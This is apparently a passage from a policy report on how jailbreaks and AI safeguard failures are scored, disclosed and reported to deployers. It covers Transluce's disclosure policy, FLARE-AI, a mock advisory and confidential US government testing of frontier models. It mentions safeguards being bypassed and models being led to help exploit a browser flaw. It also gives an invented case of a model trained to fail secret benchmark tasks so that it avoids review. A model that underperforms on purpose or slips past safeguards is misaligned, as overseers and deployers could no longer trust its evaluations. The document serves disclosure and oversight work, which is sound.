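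Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score. A technique scores zero on this axis if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public. Suppose that discoverability, like capability gain, runs from 0 to 4, and that a technique scores 2 on each of the other three axes. Its total is 6 while only the finder and Anthropic know about it, and 10 once the finder posts it online, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Publishing a software flaw, by contrast, can eventually lower a jailbreak's score, because scanners can then be updated to detect the flaw.

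This is right as a measure of present danger but misleading as a measure of how badly a safeguard failed. A developer that makes people who find jailbreaks keep them secret will tend to have lower scores than one that lets them publish, even if its filters are no better. It could also refuse permission to publish on the grounds that publication would raise the score. The scale partly allows for this by giving the full score to a technique that is easy enough to find, even if nobody has published it.

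0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI, calculates severity without this effect. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV is the share of tested developers whose models the technique affects and BM is the share of tested models. The other terms cover how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. With everything else equal, a technique that works on the models of all five developers tested scores two points more than one that works on a single developer's. Posting the technique online changes none of the four terms. A deployer choosing a backup supplier would learn more from this score, since a backup with the same weakness is not much of a backup.

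Neither scale measures harm to a deployer. A jailbreak that made the retailer's chatbot insult customers would not count on Anthropic's scale, but the retailer would still want to know about it right away.

### How outside testers decide

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the first version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws.

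To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be clearly undesirable and reproducible, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. These vulnerabilities include ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce then publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers and the platforms that host the affected model, which would include a cloud company but probably not a shop with a chatbot.

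For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it soon, and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much. If the retailer's model tends to agree with customers who propose mixing two garden chemicals, an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that, and the retailer should know at once. Under these rules, a deployer may hear of a behavioural flaw as soon as the developer does, but wait two months to hear of a jailbreak.

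Transluce's policy is least clear about universal jailbreaks that nobody knows how to fix. It lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix. Transluce may also withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially for models with open weights, where no one can repair the copies in use. This is defensible, but companies running a downloaded model with a permanent weakness may get the vaguest warnings, even though they depend most on warnings from outside.

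As another exception, Transluce may keep some of its attack examples from the developer to test whether repairs are reliable. If the repaired model resists the examples the developer has seen but fails on the others, the developer has blocked particular prompts and left the underlying weakness in place. The test result would be very useful to deployers and would not reveal the attack method.

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

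SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by showing developers its reports before publication. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it looks bad. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details and states in the public report whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Deployers don't get an earlier or fuller version. Transluce acknowledges that a confidentiality agreement with a developer may override its normal practice.

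### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that lets someone who finds a flaw fill in one form and send the report to many organisations. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and the number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

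The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise it requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields. It then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the finder named. The finder chooses who gets the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default. That is wise, because a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves.

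Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of a model failed and whether the finder reached it through the developer's website, the developer's API or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Someone who breaks the retailer's chatbot can't see whether the fault lies in the model, the developer's filter or the retailer's instructions, and may well write to the retailer first. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 treats coordinated disclosure as part of responsible deployment and expects operators to test a system before they deploy it. HackerOne sells disclosure and testing services, but even a small shop can set up an address for such reports and find out whom to contact at its supplier.

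FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. They estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a finder a day or more, so the system could save considerable time. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that deployers inherit through the supply chain, for example through an API.

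One of FLARE-AI's routes may still reach deployers, because it connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts will review a report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and "integrators" it affects. An integrator is a company that puts someone else's technology into its own product, such as the retailer's software supplier. CERT/CC can also give the flaw a public reference number and publish a note for users. It will have difficulty finding the integrators, because it is hard to tell from the outside which products use a hosted model. The developer has the customer list, so CERT/CC could write the warning and ask the developer to send it.

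Other proposals go further and call for a dedicated clearing house. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for shared reporting and coordination infrastructure, including a Disclosure Coordination Center. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would accept reports year-round from finders whose identity it had checked, grade them on a common rubric, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that developers had contributed to. Because such a body might hire Gleave's organisation as a specialist, support from other sources matters, and Longpre and colleagues' survey provides some.

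This clearing house's list of first recipients leaves out deployers. They would benefit from its statistics on how many jailbreaks finders had reported for each model, how severe these were, and how long repairs took. Suppose one developer has 12 serious jailbreaks reported a year and repairs each in two days, while another has six and takes ten days for each. If the repair periods don't overlap, the first developer's customers spend 24 days a year exposed to a known jailbreak and the second's spend 60, so the first is the better supplier on this measure despite having more jailbreaks. It may have more only because more people were looking. These totals also leave out how long each jailbreak existed before anyone reported it.

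The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for developers to share information about newly found jailbreaks privately with each other. Deployers are not part of it, and how much developers use it is not public.

### An advisory for deployers

A useful advisory tells deployers what to do and leaves out how the attack works. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly advises evaluators to report uncertainty and limitations, but to withhold details that could enable misuse, make a system less safe or spoil later tests.

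The following is an invented advisory for a hosted model. The developer would send it after the repair.

| Item | What the advisory says |
| --- | --- |
| Affected | Version 4, through our API and two cloud services. Version 5 is not affected. |
| Type of harm | The model could help with attacks on computer systems. We have found no effect on our biology filters. |
| Severity | CJS-2, scored by us on 14 March. The technique is not public, as far as we know. |
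| Dates | Version 4 had the weakness from its release on 10 January. We received the report on 3 March and completed the repair on 12 March. |
| Your account | We searched the 30 days of traffic we keep and will write to you separately if we found a match. |
| Side effects | The filter now blocks more harmless questions about network settings. Please test your product again. |
| What remains | The repair stopped 97 per cent of test attacks that we had not used to build it. |
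| Action | Keep your own filter on. Report suspicious answers to the address below. |
| Next update | 12 April, or sooner if the technique becomes public. |

Most of this is level 1 or 2. It contains no prompts, harmful answers, thresholds or descriptions of the inputs that got through. Knowing that 3 per cent of attacks still succeed will encourage an attacker but give no other help. The retailer can use the same information to decide whether to move to version 5, retest its chatbot and tell its staff what to look out for.

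In this example, a developer might prefer to count from the day it received the report, which gives nine days, although the model had the weakness for 61 days. Thirty days of records go back only to the middle of February, so neither the developer nor the retailer could rule out earlier misuse unless the retailer had kept its own logs.

Where it can, the developer should search old records for newly found jailbreaks itself. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* suggests that a neutral group might publish detection rules and response guidance for AI systems. Response guidance is safe to share widely, but a detection rule precise enough to find one jailbreak in old records might also show a reader what the jailbreak looks like. If the developer runs the rule itself, it can tell the retailer whether anyone attacked its chatbot without revealing the rule.

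Before the repair, the developer can say much less. If it writes to 4,000 deployers and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the letter, the chance of at least one leak is about 98 per cent. With 20 recipients, it is about 2 per cent. An early letter to every customer should therefore contain nothing that would cause harm if it became public. If the weakness affects only products that accept uploaded files, the developer could switch off uploads itself for the few days the repair takes and tell those customers that the feature is unavailable for security reasons. It could explain more to a hospital that can't do without uploads.

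For a downloaded model, the advisory has to be public, because the developer has no complete list of users and no repair to wait for. The developer could warn users not to rely on version 4's refusals to prevent help with cyberattacks, and advise them to put a separate filter in front of the model or install version 5. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists but would still have to find it, while deployers who watch for such notices would know enough to act.

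## Confidential US government testing of frontier models

Government testers can examine a model more closely than an outsider looking for jailbreaks, because developers often give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does much of this work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from its parent agency, NIST. An executive order the next month gave security agencies a larger role, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments.

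### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before his administration's restrictions took Fable 5 offline. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

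In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

Press reports usually describe this access as lasting up to 30 days before a model's public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the trusted partners, which may come earlier. If the partners had a model for a month before the public did, government testing could begin two months before the public release. An earlier draft of the order asked for up to 90 days before public release, but companies argued that this would slow them down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

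Submission is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a deployer can't use it to demand test results.

In practice developers may feel less free to decline, because the government showed with Fable 5 that it can restrict a model by other means. The Next Web calls the combination of classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly challenge.

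The benchmark measures what a model can do in a cyberattack, not how well its safeguards prevent that use. A model just below the threshold may have much worse filters than a highly capable one. Even if the government published a list of covered models, it would not show the retailer how often any model's filters fail.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. In August the White House launched Gold Eagle, which The Next Web describes as coordinating AI-powered cyber defence, but it is unclear whether Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse.

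The clearinghouse could help the retailer with a faulty payment plug-in. But section 2(d) covers software flaws and doesn't mention jailbreaks, so this clearinghouse falls well short of the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anthropic has promised to join the section 2(d) clearinghouse. It has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let government partners test the safeguards it builds in response, but neither promise covers deployers.

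### From June to December

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

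The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require the government to publish either. A White House official told Axios that officials weren't going to "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, but it kept testing internally, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Commerce Department had already removed the May announcement of new testing agreements from its website.

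By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. This makes the center's judgements harder to take on trust, because outsiders would struggle to notice political pressure on an unpublished test.

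### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for the individual test tasks. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. According to a Semafor column, early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could be valuable to the US government, which would want to keep it private anyway.

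Developers could also cheat if they knew the tasks. In an invented example, a model counts as covered if it completes 60 per cent of 200 tasks, and a new model can complete 140 (70 per cent). A developer that wanted to avoid review and knew 40 of those 140 tasks could train the model to fail them. The score would drop to 50 per cent, though the model would be almost as dangerous as before.

These arguments hardly apply to the framework, which is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Most of these rules would be of little use to an attacker. The names of partners holding unreleased models and details of how the government protects its own copies could help someone steal a model, but the White House could remove those passages and publish the rest.

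Hickok objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Outside researchers and smaller companies can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology.

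Secrecy may also favour large developers, which have seen the framework and can plan their releases around it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

The Semafor column expresses less concern, arguing that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. That may be true, but outside criticism helps most when a method is immature.

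### An "extraordinarily strong" verdict

On 30 June, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the model's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have issued its own statement, which is unsurprising given the order to stop publishing, so the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence account of the researchers' view.

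Anthropic's report is probably accurate, since misquoting a government office would have been reckless just after spending two weeks persuading the government to restore its product. The table shows what a security firm building on Fable 5 could learn from the report.

| The firm's question | What it can conclude | What it would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did government testers examine the safeguards? | Yes, if Anthropic is right | Dates, hours of work and versions tested |
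| Do the safeguards stop most cyberattack requests? | Probably | Number of attempts and failure rate |
| Can anyone get past them? | Yes, because the verdict includes the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed | How much effort it takes, and what an attacker gains |
| Are the new safeguards better than the old? | Nothing, since both get the same praise | Separate failure rates |
| Do the biology filters work too? | Nothing | The kinds of harm tested |
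| Are some languages or file formats weaker? | Nothing | Results for each kind of input |
| Will the filters block the firm's legitimate work? | Nothing | The false alarm rate |
| Is a competitor's model safer? | Nothing | The same test on both models |

Even a perfect score would mean little without the number of attempts, as with OpenAI's small set of extremism prompts. If 50 randomly chosen attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. If 2,000 failed, the upper limit would be about 0.15 per cent, yet "extraordinarily strong" could describe either result.

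The new classifier's block rate of over 99 per cent doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to the technique in Amazon's report.

Other outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards show how much more a developer can safely report. According to SC Media, a private bounty drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks, and another tester found that the model complied with no single-message cyberattack request across 30 publicly known techniques. A third firm, Trajectory Labs, put Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8 and got that model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser after five days' work. These results show deployers that well-known techniques mostly fail and that a patient expert may still succeed, without giving attackers a method.

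The firm can reasonably count CAISI's verdict in Fable 5's favour when choosing a supplier. But it shouldn't remove its own filter because of the verdict, or tell clients that the government has certified its product.

### Public methods and signed summaries

The government could publish its method and keep only the test tasks secret. The method would include the kinds and number of tasks, the tools and time the model gets, and how testers score the answers. Outsiders could then spot a badly designed test. For example, a model that succeeds on 10 per cent of independent attempts at a task will probably fail on a single attempt, but has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. An expert who knows how many attempts the testers allow can judge whether the test resembles a real attack, without seeing the task.

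Keeping the tasks secret takes care because sending them to a hosted model leaves copies on the developer's computers. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, which should reduce that problem. In March, CAISI also began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

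A signed summary of the results would be more useful to deployers than the method alone. In an invented example, CAISI or an outside auditor could report that it tried 600 cyberattack requests in three languages, and that 12 (2 per cent) got past the old safeguards and three (0.5 per cent) got past the new ones. It could add that it didn't test the biology filters or measure false alarms. The security firm could then weigh the improvement against the extra false alarms in its own records.

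The summary would be a level 2 disclosure, and the developer could send the names of the three languages to customers privately.

Something like this already happens with the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. But the developer writes the card and may leave out embarrassing findings. The tester should therefore sign the summary and state whether anything missing would change its conclusions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

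### The auditor in the September accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether their controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

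The accord is voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois law provides for. It doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

"As intended" is a weak standard for a deployer. If a developer sets its filter's threshold knowing that the filter will miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, the filter is operating as intended when it misses 5 per cent. The auditor also reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and none of the commitments quoted from the accord requires the company to publish the findings or give them to customers.

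At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against.

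Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing safeguards. Those standards could include a short summary for customers that gives the audit's scope and the failure rates. Until they do, a deployer that wants the auditor's findings will have to negotiate for them in its contract, and the garden retailer is unlikely to get them.
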